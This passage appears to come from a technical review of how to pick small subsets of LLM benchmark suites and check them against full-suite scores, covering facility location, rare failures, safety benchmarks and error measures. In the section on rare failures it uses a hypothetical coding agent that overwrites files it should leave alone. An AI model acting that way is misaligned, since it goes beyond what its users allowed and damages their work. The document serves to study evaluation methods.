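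### A suite of 35 unequal benchmarks

The comparison by Yao and colleagues differs from these tests because it combines very large and very small benchmarks but gives them equal weight in the score. MMLU and MMLU-Pro have 26,074 of the 61,498 items, or 42% of the pool. If we draw 80 items from the whole pool at random, the expected numbers are:

| Benchmarks | Items in the pool | Expected items in a draw of 80 | Weight in the full score |
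|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 26,074 | 33.9 | 2/35 |
| All six mathematics benchmarks | 1,652 | 2.1 | 6/35 |
| GPQA | 198 | 0.26 | 1/35 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.04 | 1/35 |

Adding up the chances for all 35 benchmarks shows that such a draw would include items from only 18 or 19 of them on average, or about 25 with 200 items. The 34 items from MMLU and MMLU-Pro would together determine about a ninth of the estimated score, while a single item from GPQA would determine about a nineteenth and set that benchmark's score to 0% or 100%. The mathematics score would depend on about two items, and roughly 11% of draws would include no mathematics items.

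This is a poor way to sample a suite whose benchmarks have equal weight. The obvious alternative is to draw the same number of items at random from each benchmark. In the smallest subset that Yao and colleagues tested, which has 70 items, each benchmark would get two. They do not describe how they made their random draw, and they report no draw with equal numbers from each benchmark.

We can estimate the error that a random draw spread evenly across the benchmarks would have had. Suppose a model scores 40% on half of the benchmarks and 80% on the other half, so its overall score is 60%. The average variance of its results within a benchmark is 0.20. With $k$ items, the standard error of the overall score is about $\sqrt{0.20/k}$, and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the true score, as Yao and colleagues do.

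| Method | 80 items | 120 items | 160 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Random draw, as reported | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Random draw with equal quotas, calculated | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

In this calculation, facility location is still better with 80 items, but its advantage is half as large. With 120 or more items, the draw with equal quotas is better. For a capability with seven benchmarks, the same calculation gives an error of about 15% with 80 items and 9% with 200, compared with 14.1% and 11.3% for facility location.

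These figures depend on the assumed scores. If the model scored 30% and 70% on the two halves, the overall error would be 8.2% with 80 items and 5.2% with 200. Facility location would then be clearly better with 80 items and about equal with 200. This calculation can't replace the missing experiment, but it suggests that any real advantage of facility location is limited to very small subsets.

The reported errors also suggest that the random draw had no quotas. Its error barely fell between 80 and 200 items, but would have fallen by 37%, to 5.3%, if it had come from chance alone. The error could have fallen so slowly because the draw left out many of the smaller benchmarks.

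### Benchmarks with no chosen items

Yao and colleagues leave benchmarks with no chosen items out of the estimated score. This can cause a large error even when every chosen item is typical of its benchmark. Suppose a model averages 60% over all 35 benchmarks but 50% on the 17 that the draw misses. Its average on the other 18 is 69%, so the estimate is 9 points too high.

It is unclear from Yao and colleagues' definition whether benchmarks missing from a subset also drop out of the true score. If they do, a subset would not be penalized for leaving out a benchmark, and each method would be estimating a slightly different score. However, Yao and colleagues say some selection rules failed because they picked mostly from a single benchmark, which makes more sense if the true score covers all 35.

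Facility location probably misses the smallest benchmarks too. In a subset of 80, each chosen item represents about 769 items on average, far more than AIME 2025 contains. Facility location is more likely to help with benchmarks of a few hundred items. SWE-bench, for example, has 500 tasks for each of its two agent setups, and a random draw of 80 would miss each set about half the time.

### Tuning on model scores

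Facility location had another advantage over the random draw, because Yao and colleagues tuned its parameter $\alpha$ on the scores of 12 models, which meant using scores to pick the best of several subsets. They tested it on the other six models, but the same items tend to be hard for different models, so a subset that is well balanced for the first 12 is likely to be well balanced for the other six.

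The comparison would have been fairer if Yao and colleagues had made several random draws and kept the one with the lowest capability error on the same 12 models. Even with only six draws, the smallest common shift (the error that all the models share) is on average less than a quarter of the size of a typical one. The real gain would be smaller, because no group of 12 models represents the others perfectly and the choice has to balance five capabilities. When Ling and colleagues chose $\alpha$ without scores, facility location lost to the random draw, but their test differed in too many other ways to show that tuning made the difference.

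### Facility location without the barrier

With the barrier between benchmarks, facility location has information that a simple random draw lacks. But it still beat the random draw when it was run without the barrier, which is the best evidence that the embeddings themselves help.

The embeddings may help mostly by separating one benchmark from another. Yao and colleagues keep the structure of each item's data in the embedded text so that differences in format affect the similarities. A function-calling task with a list of tools, a bug report with a patch and a multiple-choice question with four options look very different, so each benchmark is likely to form its own group. Facility location can then find many of these groups without labels. This would be useful for a large, unlabeled collection of prompts, but evaluators who combine known benchmarks already have the labels.

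The tests on single benchmarks support this interpretation. In those tests, embeddings can only separate items within a benchmark, where they carry little information about models' results, and the advantage over a random draw disappears. For the suite, comparing facility location without score-based tuning to a random draw with equal quotas would settle the question. If facility location still had a smaller error, its embeddings would also have to be helping to choose items within benchmarks.

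### A task-balanced comparison with audio models

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, used a better-matched random draw on speech models. Their pool has about 16,000 items from 40 tasks, and each task counts equally in the full score. Their random draw gives each task the same expected number of items, whatever its size.

They compared it with clusters of text embeddings from an OpenAI model, compressed from 3,072 numbers to 50. They ran k-means with weights that made every task count equally, chose the item nearest to each center, and weighted its result by its cluster's total weight. This method used no model scores. They also tried embeddings of the sound recordings, anchor points based on past scores, and a combination of text, sound, past scores and labels for the type of input and output.

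Gan and colleagues used 18 models. In each round, they gave the score-based methods the results of 12 models and tested every method on the other six. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between subset scores and full scores. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, so it doesn't penalize a subset for shifting every model's score by the same amount.

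| Method | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-balanced random draw | 0.559 | 0.718 | 0.784 | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.959 |
| Text embeddings | 0.466 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.877 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
| Sound embeddings | 0.736 | 0.445 | 0.672 | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| Past scores (anchor points) | 0.797 | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
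| Text, sound, past scores and labels | 0.651 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.934 | 0.963 | 0.977 |

Even with weights for cluster size, choosing by text embeddings had no consistent advantage over a random draw that took the tasks into account. Text embeddings were slightly better with 50 items, about equal with 30 and 100, and worse with 10, 20 and 200. Averaged over sizes from 10 to 200, the correlation was 0.856 for text embeddings and 0.891 for the random draw. Text embeddings needed fewer items to reach a correlation of 0.90 (60, compared with 83 for the random draw) but more to reach 0.95 (350, compared with 164).

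A result at a single subset size can be misleading. The correlation for the sound embeddings was 0.736 with 10 items but only 0.445 with 20. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the overall error of k-means on text embeddings also got worse with a larger subset, rising from 8.0% with 80 items to 12.4% with 160. Methods like these try few different subsets at each size, so one lucky or unlucky choice can strongly affect the result.

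The combined method was the best in the table for subsets of 50 or more items, but its embeddings include the 12 models' scores. Anchor points, which used only those scores, averaged 0.927 across the subset sizes, compared with 0.943 for the combined method. Adding content to past scores may therefore help a little, but the combined method's lead over the random draw is not evidence that content alone is enough.

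## Failure modes and rare capabilities a subset can miss

Rare failures have almost no effect on average errors or rank correlations. Suppose a coding agent sometimes overwrites files it should leave alone, and does so on 5 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. Those five items can change the agent's score by at most half a percentage point. A subset that contains none of them can therefore match the full score almost exactly and still miss the fault.

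For a random draw, we can calculate the risk. If a fault appears on 0.5% of the items in a large pool, each drawn item has a 99.5% chance of not showing it, so a draw of 200 misses it entirely with a probability of

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37.$$

The probability is slightly lower in the pool of 1,000, at 33%, because the draw takes a fifth of the items. The table gives the chance of missing a fault entirely in a large pool.

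| Share of items with the fault | 100 items drawn | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |

Reviewers may also miss the fault even when the draw includes an item that shows it. If the agent solves 70% of the benchmark, a draw of 200 items contains about 60 failures, and on average only one of them comes from overwriting files. The chance of seeing three or more, which might suggest a pattern, is 8%.

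Each new random draw has a 37% chance of missing the fault. An evaluator who draws 200 new items for each of five versions of the agent therefore has less than a 1% chance of missing a persistent fault all five times. An evaluator who keeps the same 200 items either has the relevant items every time or never has them. This also applies to a reused random draw, but the evaluator knew the risk when making the draw. A rule such as facility location always returns the same items, so there is no such probability to calculate, and we can't tell whether the subset includes the failures without knowing where they are.

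If a model makes no errors on 200 random items, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 1.5% of the pool. We can't set any such limit when the 200 items were chosen by embeddings, unless we assume that they are typical of the pool.

### Failures that share a topic

Choosing by content is most likely to help when failures are concentrated in one subject. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, solved 75.1% of problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of problems about analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Problems of the same kind use similar vocabulary, so a selection rule that covers the embedding space would probably include some of both kinds.

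EvalTree finds such groups by building a tree of skills. A language model reads each question with its solution and describes the skill the question requires, leaving out its specific content. The method embeds these descriptions, divides them into two to ten clusters, and keeps dividing each cluster until it reaches single questions. A language model also describes each group.

To find weaknesses, EvalTree tests whether a model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold. For example, if a model is good at basic arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra, the method should report abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

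The tests need the model's result on every item, but building the tree needs only the questions and their solutions. An evaluator could therefore build the tree for a new benchmark before running any models and draw some items from each branch. Zeng and colleagues did not try this.

A subset can include a weak group but have too few of its items to detect the weakness. With ten problems from each of the two MATH groups, the difference between GPT-4o mini's scores would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points, nearly as large as the true gap of 26. With 50 from each group, it would be about 9 points. A subset of 200 items that covers 40 topics has only five items per topic, which is enough to find a topic the model cannot handle at all but not one where it is only weaker.

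A weak group can also reveal a problem with the evaluation. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In a group about ethical and sensitive communication, two much weaker models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A subset without these prompts would have hidden this problem.

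Researchers were already looking for groups of inputs on which a model does poorly before language models became the main focus. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studied models that classify photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. In one example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to rely on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. They often missed collapsed lungs in patients who did not yet have a drain.

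Domino clusters inputs using their embeddings, the model's predictions, and the correct labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 cases where they knew which group of inputs the model was weak on. It identified the group in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Domino missed most of the groups even though it used the model's errors, which a content-only selector doesn't have. However, embeddings have improved since 2022, and these were not text benchmarks.

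### Failures set off by a number or a tool

Other failures depend on a detail of the prompt that has little to do with its topic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for very rare errors on school mathematics problems. They changed the names and numbers in nine problem templates to produce about 100,000 versions of each, and ran three small models on them. They took a majority vote over several answers to each version, which removes most random slips.

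In one template, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures on this template by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI run with low reasoning effort, came from versions in which the second fraction was 2/7. In one of these, the juggler has 168 balls and half are golf balls, so 24 are blue, but the model answered 12. Similarly, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on another template came from versions with an area of 35, where it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

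Embeddings tend to change little when only a number changes, so these versions would probably look like near-copies. If a benchmark contained 100 versions of the juggling problem, five of them with 2/7, a rule that removes near-copies might keep only one. It would then probably discard all five versions that reveal the error.

Kim and colleagues find such errors by using the model's own results to decide what to test next. They begin with random versions, see which values are common among the failures, and shift the sampling toward those values. This makes failures too common in the sample, so they give each failure on a version $z$ a weight of

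$$w(z) = \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)},$$

where $P$ is the version's probability under uniform sampling and $Q$ is its probability under the new sampling. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of versions tested.

Suppose 5% of versions contain 2/7, and a model fails on 1% of those and on no others. Its true failure rate is 0.05%, so 2,000 random versions would produce one failure on average. If half of the 2,000 versions contained 2/7, we would expect ten failures. Each would have a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the estimate would still be (10 × 0.1)/2,000, or 0.05%. This estimate would be much more precise because it is based on ten failures instead of one.

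In the best case, this approach needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. For the other combinations of model and template, the saving ranged from almost none to about 17-fold. The approach works best when failures are rare and concentrated. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed only 2.6% of the time on one template, but its failures were spread much more evenly over the possible values.

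*ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for model failures and clusters them, reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's error rate and the number of clusters found. As models improve, their remaining failures may therefore come from fewer causes, and a small subset is less likely to include any given one.

Some of these errors are too rare for even a full benchmark to detect reliably. On one template, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On 1,000 random versions of that template, the first model would make no errors 78% of the time and the second 54%, so both would often get perfect scores even though the second fails 2.4 times as often.

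A subset can also miss failures that depend on prompt length. Kjorvezir and colleagues average a prompt's token vectors, so the number of tokens has little direct influence on the embedding. A model that loses track of an instruction in very long prompts could fail on items scattered across many topics. An evaluator who knows about this risk can stratify by prompt length.

Failures that develop during a task are harder to anticipate. For agent benchmarks, Yao and colleagues embed the list of tools, the initial state of the task and the expected actions along with the prompt. But if an agent's first command fails halfway and leaves a file partly edited, the agent may carry on as if nothing had happened. The partly edited file that leads to this second mistake isn't described in the embedded text, because the agent created it during the task. Similarly, when a model contradicts something it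 said three turns earlier in a conversation, the embedded text doesn't include the earlier statement.

Kjorvezir and colleagues tested only single-turn benchmarks so that each item was an independent piece of text. They suggest their method could extend to agents by comparing tool calls and outcomes. But tool calls and outcomes depend on the agent, so an evaluator would need features of the task itself or recordings from reference agents.

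### Subjects missing from the full suite

A subset cannot reveal a failure that no item in the full suite tests. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in benchmarks using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one concept. A language model labels each feature with what it seems to represent.

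A concept's coverage in a benchmark is the sum of how strongly it is active over all the prompts, divided by the average total for all concepts. If three concepts have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average is 3 and their coverage is 2, 1 and 0. Each concept's coverage is then averaged over the benchmarks.

In one analysis, a suite of ten common benchmarks missed 314 of Llama 3.1 8B's concepts, about 1% of the total. The missing concepts included requirements for complying with regulations and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay was among the concepts with the lowest coverage. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench, computer security was among the most underrepresented concepts, and none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a security project.

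Bohacek and colleagues also calculated the model's average score on each concept, giving more weight to items where the concept was more active. Politely rejecting inappropriate requests and maintaining boundaries were among the lowest-scoring concepts. This suggests that models may do worst on some of the things benchmarks test least. However, the score measures whether the model got those items right, which is not always the same as refusing well. They also note that a concept can score low simply because it appears in difficult items.

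They decided against general text embeddings because these don't reflect what the tested model itself represents, and their individual numbers are hard to interpret. But a sparse autoencoder can't find a gap for a concept the model doesn't represent at all.

Measuring coverage this way requires running a model on the prompts but not grading its answers, so an evaluator could check which concepts a subset has lost even on a new benchmark. The concepts can come from a model other than the one being tested, since those from Gemma 2 2B led to broadly similar themes.

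Removing a few items can hide weaknesses. When Bohacek and colleagues removed the 100 items most closely associated with the weakest concepts, less than 1% of the data, the median score over concepts rose by 1.3% on average. Removing the items associated with the strongest concepts lowered it by 0.6%.

### Errors that cancel in the overall score

Even large errors on whole capabilities can disappear in an average, as in the earlier algebra and geometry example. In the invented example below, the overall score averages a coding score and a tool-use score.

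| | Coding | Tool use | Overall | Overall error | Capability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 80% | 40% | 60% | – | – |
| Subset P | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Subset Q | 78% | 38% | 58% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

Subset P makes the model look 10 points worse at coding and 10 points better at tool use than it is. These errors cancel, so the overall score is exactly right. Subset Q is close on both capabilities, but its small errors go in the same direction, so they don't cancel. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would choose subset P and could conclude that the model is ready to use tools when it fails most tool-use tasks.

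The last two columns use the measures that Yao and colleagues report. For one model with true capability scores $s_c$, subset estimates $\hat{s}_c$ and $C$ capabilities, they are

$$\text{overall error} = \frac{|\hat{s} - s|}{s}, \qquad \text{capability error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{|\hat{s}_c - s_c|}{s_c}.$$

Positive and negative errors from different capabilities can cancel in the overall error because the absolute value is taken after they are combined. The capability error avoids this by taking the absolute value for each capability before averaging. For subset P, the capability error is the average of 10/80 and 10/40. Yao and colleagues report both errors because a subset can estimate the overall score almost perfectly even when its estimate for every capability is bad.

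The mutual-information DPP had this problem with 200 items, and the problem was worse with 120. Its overall error was slightly lower than the random draw's (8.5% versus 9.1%), but its capability error was higher (31.7% versus 17.9%).

Errors can also cancel within a capability. Yao and colleagues use five broad categories, each averaged over several benchmarks, so a subset that is too easy on one coding benchmark and too hard on another could still give an accurate coding average. Scores for narrower groups would reveal these errors, but each would be based on fewer items and have more random error. Reporting capability scores therefore helps reveal broad weaknesses much more than rare faults.

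### Does diversity help to catch rare failures?

Supporters of diverse subsets can argue that a random draw tends to miss rare items. For the independent-set method, which keeps chosen items a minimum distance apart, a simple proof supports this argument. Suppose a pool of 1,000 contains five unusual items that are farther than the minimum distance from all the others. The largest independent set must contain at least one of them, because otherwise adding one would make the set larger. A random draw of 200 has a 33% chance of missing all five.

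But if the five items are close to one another, the method may keep only one. If the model fails on just two of the five, one arbitrary pick has a 40% chance of finding a failure. A random draw of 200 has a 36% chance of including at least one of the two, so the method's advantage nearly disappears. The survey by Ling and colleagues adds that items that look diverse in embedding space may still test similar abilities, in which case the method selects items for differences in wording.

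The proof also depends on the minimum distance. Raising it makes the subset smaller, but the unusual items may count as neighbors of a larger group, and one item from that group can exclude them all. The heaviest pruning by Kjorvezir and colleagues left 11 prompts on average, which is too few to include each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro.

Facility location protects rare items even less, because it favors large groups. Five unusual items can add at most 5 to the total it maximizes, however important they are.

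Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that heavy pruning may omit rare but important capabilities, which matters especially for safety evaluations. They advise against discarding unusual cases just to make coverage more even. They also warn that the method can amplify biases in the embedding model. For example, if the model places all prompts in an uncommon language close together, the method may treat them as redundant and keep very few.

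### Safety benchmarks

No published study appears to have tested whether a subset of a safety benchmark chosen only by prompt content reveals the same failures as the full benchmark. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) comes closest. It uses facility location to choose 50 of 278 prompts from the safety benchmark HarmBench and reports 11% better coverage of the embedding space than a random draw, but coverage doesn't measure how many unsafe responses the subset would reveal.

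There is more evidence on subsets chosen with past scores. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested such subsets on six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. They measured how well the subsets ranked ten models whose scores had not been used in the selection. An adaptive test kept the rank correlation above 0.90 with as little as 0.1% of a benchmark.

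That best case was AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, so 0.1% is about six prompts per model. Six prompts can be enough to roughly rank ten models by safety if some are much safer than others. But they leave at least 308 categories untested, so they can't show that a model is safe in every category.

The method also favors prompts that separate the models well. An item's information about a model is

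$$I = a^2 P(1-P),$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones and $P$ is the model's probability of responding safely. When $P$ is 0.5, $P(1-P)$ is 0.25. When $P$ is 0.99, it is only about 0.01, so the method has little reason to choose a prompt that causes an unsafe response one time in a hundred.

Before choosing a fixed subset, Spagliardi and colleagues also discard items whose results have a variance of 0.01 or less across the models. With 82 models, a single exception gives a variance of 0.012, so the rule removes only items on which every model behaved the same way. Removing them makes sense for ranking those models, but a prompt that every earlier model responded to safely could still reveal a new fault in the next one.

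This problem matters more when average scores are high. In the same study, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic's red-teaming set. Kim and colleagues cite an OpenAI result in which GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations in 99.944% of internal safety test cases. At that rate, a million queries would produce more than 500 violations, but a random draw of 200 test cases would contain none 89% of the time.

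An evaluator can reduce the risk by running every item in the most serious categories and sampling only the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety prompts concern the most dangerous requests. The evaluator could run all 50 and a random 150 of the other 950. If the model responds safely to 92% of the first group and 98% of the second, the estimated full score is 0.05 × 92 + 0.95 × 98, or 97.7%. The estimate remains unbiased, and the evaluator sees every failure in the serious categories that a full run would show.

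This protects only the categories that someone has identified in advance. Fresh random samples or occasional full runs give the evaluator a chance to find other faults.

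## How to test whether a subset still tracks the full suite

Good coverage of the embedding space doesn't guarantee accurate scores, and neither does a good record on older models. Whatever rule chose the subset, the evaluator still has to compare its scores with full-suite scores. A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the subset, the rule that turns its results into a score, and the largest tolerable error. Publish all three before seeing any scores.
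2. Run the full suite on a panel of models from several families and generations, including some that are close in ability.
3. Compare the subset's errors on this panel with those of at least 1,000 random draws that take the same number of items from each benchmark.
4. In later use, run a random sample of the remaining items alongside the subset.
5. Run the full suite again when the models, prompts or graders have changed too much for the old test to be a good guide.

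### Fixing the subset and the tolerance

Fixing the subset before testing it rules out the after-the-fact search that Kjorvezir and colleagues warn about. If someone tries 20 subsets that are no better than random draws, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one beats 95% of random draws.

The same applies to the decision the subset is meant to support. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replays completed benchmark records to find how many tasks lead to the same decision as the full set. The number depends on how the evaluator defines the decision, so Huang advises fixing that definition and any grouping of the tasks before the replay.

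The tolerable error depends on what the scores are for. A team that adopts a new version of its product only if the score rises by at least 3 points cannot use a subset whose estimate of that gain is typically off by 4. But the tolerance also has to be larger than the noise in the full suite. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and the same check would help here. If two full runs of one model differ by 1 point, requiring the subset to match to within half a point makes no sense.

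A subset passes an *equivalence test* only if the whole confidence interval for its error lies within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 passes, an interval from 4 to 7 fails, and an interval from −1 to 8 is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test is a poor way to approve a subset because it rarely finds a significant difference when there are few items, so almost any small subset would pass.

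### Choosing the panel

The panel should resemble the models that people will later run on the subset. In their survey, Ling and colleagues recommend matching the test to the intended use. The evaluator can check whether the subset works for unfamiliar model families by keeping whole families out of every earlier step, and whether it works for future models by fixing the subset now and testing it on models released later.

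The test panel can't include models that were used to choose the subset or tune its settings. Yao and colleagues followed this rule, but their 18 models came from seven families or providers, so models from the same family could still have been used for both tuning and testing unless each family was kept in one group. Testing a subset on one Claude model after tuning it on another, for example, would be a weaker check.

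The variety of the models used in the test matters more than their number. A subset's errors tend to be similar across models, so 20 models that succeed and fail on the same items provide much less evidence than 20 varied ones.

The full run and the subset run need the same prompts, graders, decoding settings and agent software. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of using fewer prompts with the effects of other changes. Evaluators can copy the subset's results from the full run, but on agent benchmarks they should also rerun the subset for a few models. Copied results contain the same lucky and unlucky attempts as the full score, which makes the match look slightly too good.

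### Comparing with random draws

Once the panel has full results, the 1,000 random draws need no more model runs, because their scores can be calculated from those results. The draws should use the same quota for each benchmark as the subset, since a draw without quotas is a weak baseline when the benchmarks are very unequal. They should also weight the benchmarks as the full suite does.

The result is the share of draws that had smaller errors than the subset. If 700 of the 1,000 draws did better, the embeddings did not help on this panel. If the true share is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.7 with 1,000.

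A subset is good enough to use if its error is within the tolerance, even if it does no better than a typical random draw. In that case, though, the test is no evidence that the embeddings helped.

This comparison tests only one subset, which may have done well by chance. To test the selection rule, the evaluator can apply it to many random halves of the pool and compare each resulting subset with the half it was chosen from. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used 50 such trials, each with a new split of both the items and the models.

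### What each measure shows and hides

The table below applies the same eight errors to two invented panels. The models' full scores are 10 points apart in one panel and 1 point apart in the other. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Error of the subset | Far apart, full | Far apart, subset | Close, full | Close, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 90 | 88 | 62 | 60 |
| B | +2 | 80 | 82 | 61 | 63 |
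| C | −3 | 70 | 67 | 60 | 57 |
| D | +3 | 60 | 63 | 59 | 62 |
| E | −3 | 50 | 47 | 58 | 55 |
| F | +2 | 40 | 42 | 57 | 59 |
| G | +2 | 30 | 32 | 56 | 58 |
| H | +1 | 20 | 21 | 55 | 56 |

A third panel consists of four close pairs, with full scores of 90 and 89, 70 and 69, 50 and 49, and 30 and 29. The subset swaps the two scores in every pair. The usual measures give these results:

| Measure | Far apart | Close | Four close pairs |
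|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error (points) | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| MAE (points) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Overlap of the top five | 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Model pairs in the right order | 28 of 28 | 20 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The rank correlation is perfect for the first panel because no error is large enough to reorder models whose scores are 10 points apart. The same errors reduce the correlation to 0.57 when the models' scores are close. A high rank correlation may therefore mean only that the panel was easy to rank.

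The four close pairs are a more realistic warning. The subset gets all four comparisons wrong, yet the rank correlation is 0.90 and the MAE is only 1 point. The 24 easy comparisons keep the correlation high, even though an evaluator would most want to know about the four close ones.

The average signed error shows whether the subset is too easy or too hard for the panel as a whole. It can be near zero even when individual models are off by 3 points, as in the first two panels. The MAE shows the typical size of the errors but not their direction. Evaluators should also report the largest error, since an average can hide one badly misjudged model.

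Errors in different capabilities can cancel in the overall score, so each capability needs its own signed error and MAE. Capability errors are noisier because they depend on fewer items, so the fair comparison is with the capability errors of the random draws, not with the subset's overall error.

Top-five overlap suits shortlisting models, but it is coarse. It has only six possible values for a single subset, ignores the order within the list, and can drop from 1 to 0.67 when the fifth and sixth models swap places.

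Checking top-five overlap can reveal problems that rank correlation hides. In the tests by Kjorvezir and colleagues, the mildest pruning gave an average rank correlation of 0.98 but a top-five overlap of only 0.68, and the heaviest pruning reduced the overlap to 0.29. Even among configurations with a rank correlation of at least 0.70 and consistent results across repeated runs, the overlap averaged 0.56.

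The share of pairs in the right order is easy to interpret. When there are no ties, twice the share minus 1 is Kendall's tau, another common rank correlation. Both depend on how many easy pairs the panel contains, as other rank correlations do. Splitting the pairs by the size of the gap solves this. In the panel of four close pairs, the subset gets none of the four pairs with a 1-point gap right, but it gets the other 24 right.

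### How far apart two models must be

Yauney and colleagues turned this idea into a single number, the *minimum detectable ability difference*. It is the smallest gap between two models' full scores at which a subset puts at least 80% of model pairs in the right order. To find it, they grouped pairs by the size of the gap, in steps of half a point. They used public results for 470 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and for 366 models on MMLU.

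With only 10 items, even anchor points, the best method at this size, could not reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On MMLU, models had to be 12.5 points apart for tinyBenchmarks to order them reliably with 10 items, and 20 points apart for a random draw to do so.

With about 250 items, the required gap was 2 points or less for every method, and random draws had become competitive with the others. Anchor points stopped improving and, with 1,000 items, had the largest required gaps, probably because their clusters became very uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the 1,000 clusters contained a single item, and the largest 10% contained half of all items.

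Models of the same size are harder to order because their scores are often close. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to order two models, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, which 21% of the pairs didn't have.

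The required gap can also be about the same when rank correlations differ widely. With 10 items chosen by anchor points, Kendall's tau was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but the required gap was about 6 points on both. One reason is that the models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA.

Yauney and colleagues tested random draws and methods that use past results, but not methods that use embeddings of the item text. An evaluator can apply the same measure to an embedding-based subset, but a small panel of models requires grouping pairs into wider ranges of score gaps. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, which might be enough for three groups: gaps under 2 points, from 2 to 5 points, and over 5 points.

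### Error bars and paired comparisons

An 80% chance of the right order still means a mistake in one comparison out of five. For a claim that one model is better than another, evaluators usually want stronger evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score and comparing two models by their differences on each question. If $d_i$ is the difference on question $i$ and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference over $n$ questions, the standard error is

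$$\text{SE}(\bar{d}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}.$$

As in the earlier example of two models on a shared draw, this is usually smaller than the standard error from two separate samples.

Miller also derives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of $\delta$ with 80% probability in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

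Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two models' average scores varies from question to question, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the noise in a single answer from each model, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the number of answers each model gives per question. In Miller's example, with $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and no noise in the answers, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. If each model gives one pass-or-fail answer per question and both noise terms are 1/6, it takes about 3,900 questions.

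By the same formula, the smallest gap that a 198-question subset can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one noisy answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

Yauney and colleagues found a smaller gap, 2 points or less with about 250 items, partly because they set a lower standard. Two models come out in the right order 80% of the time when their gap is 0.84 standard errors, whereas Miller's test needs 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 198 questions, the lower standard would need a gap of only about 4 points. The rest of the difference is probably because real models' results vary less from each other than the example assumes.

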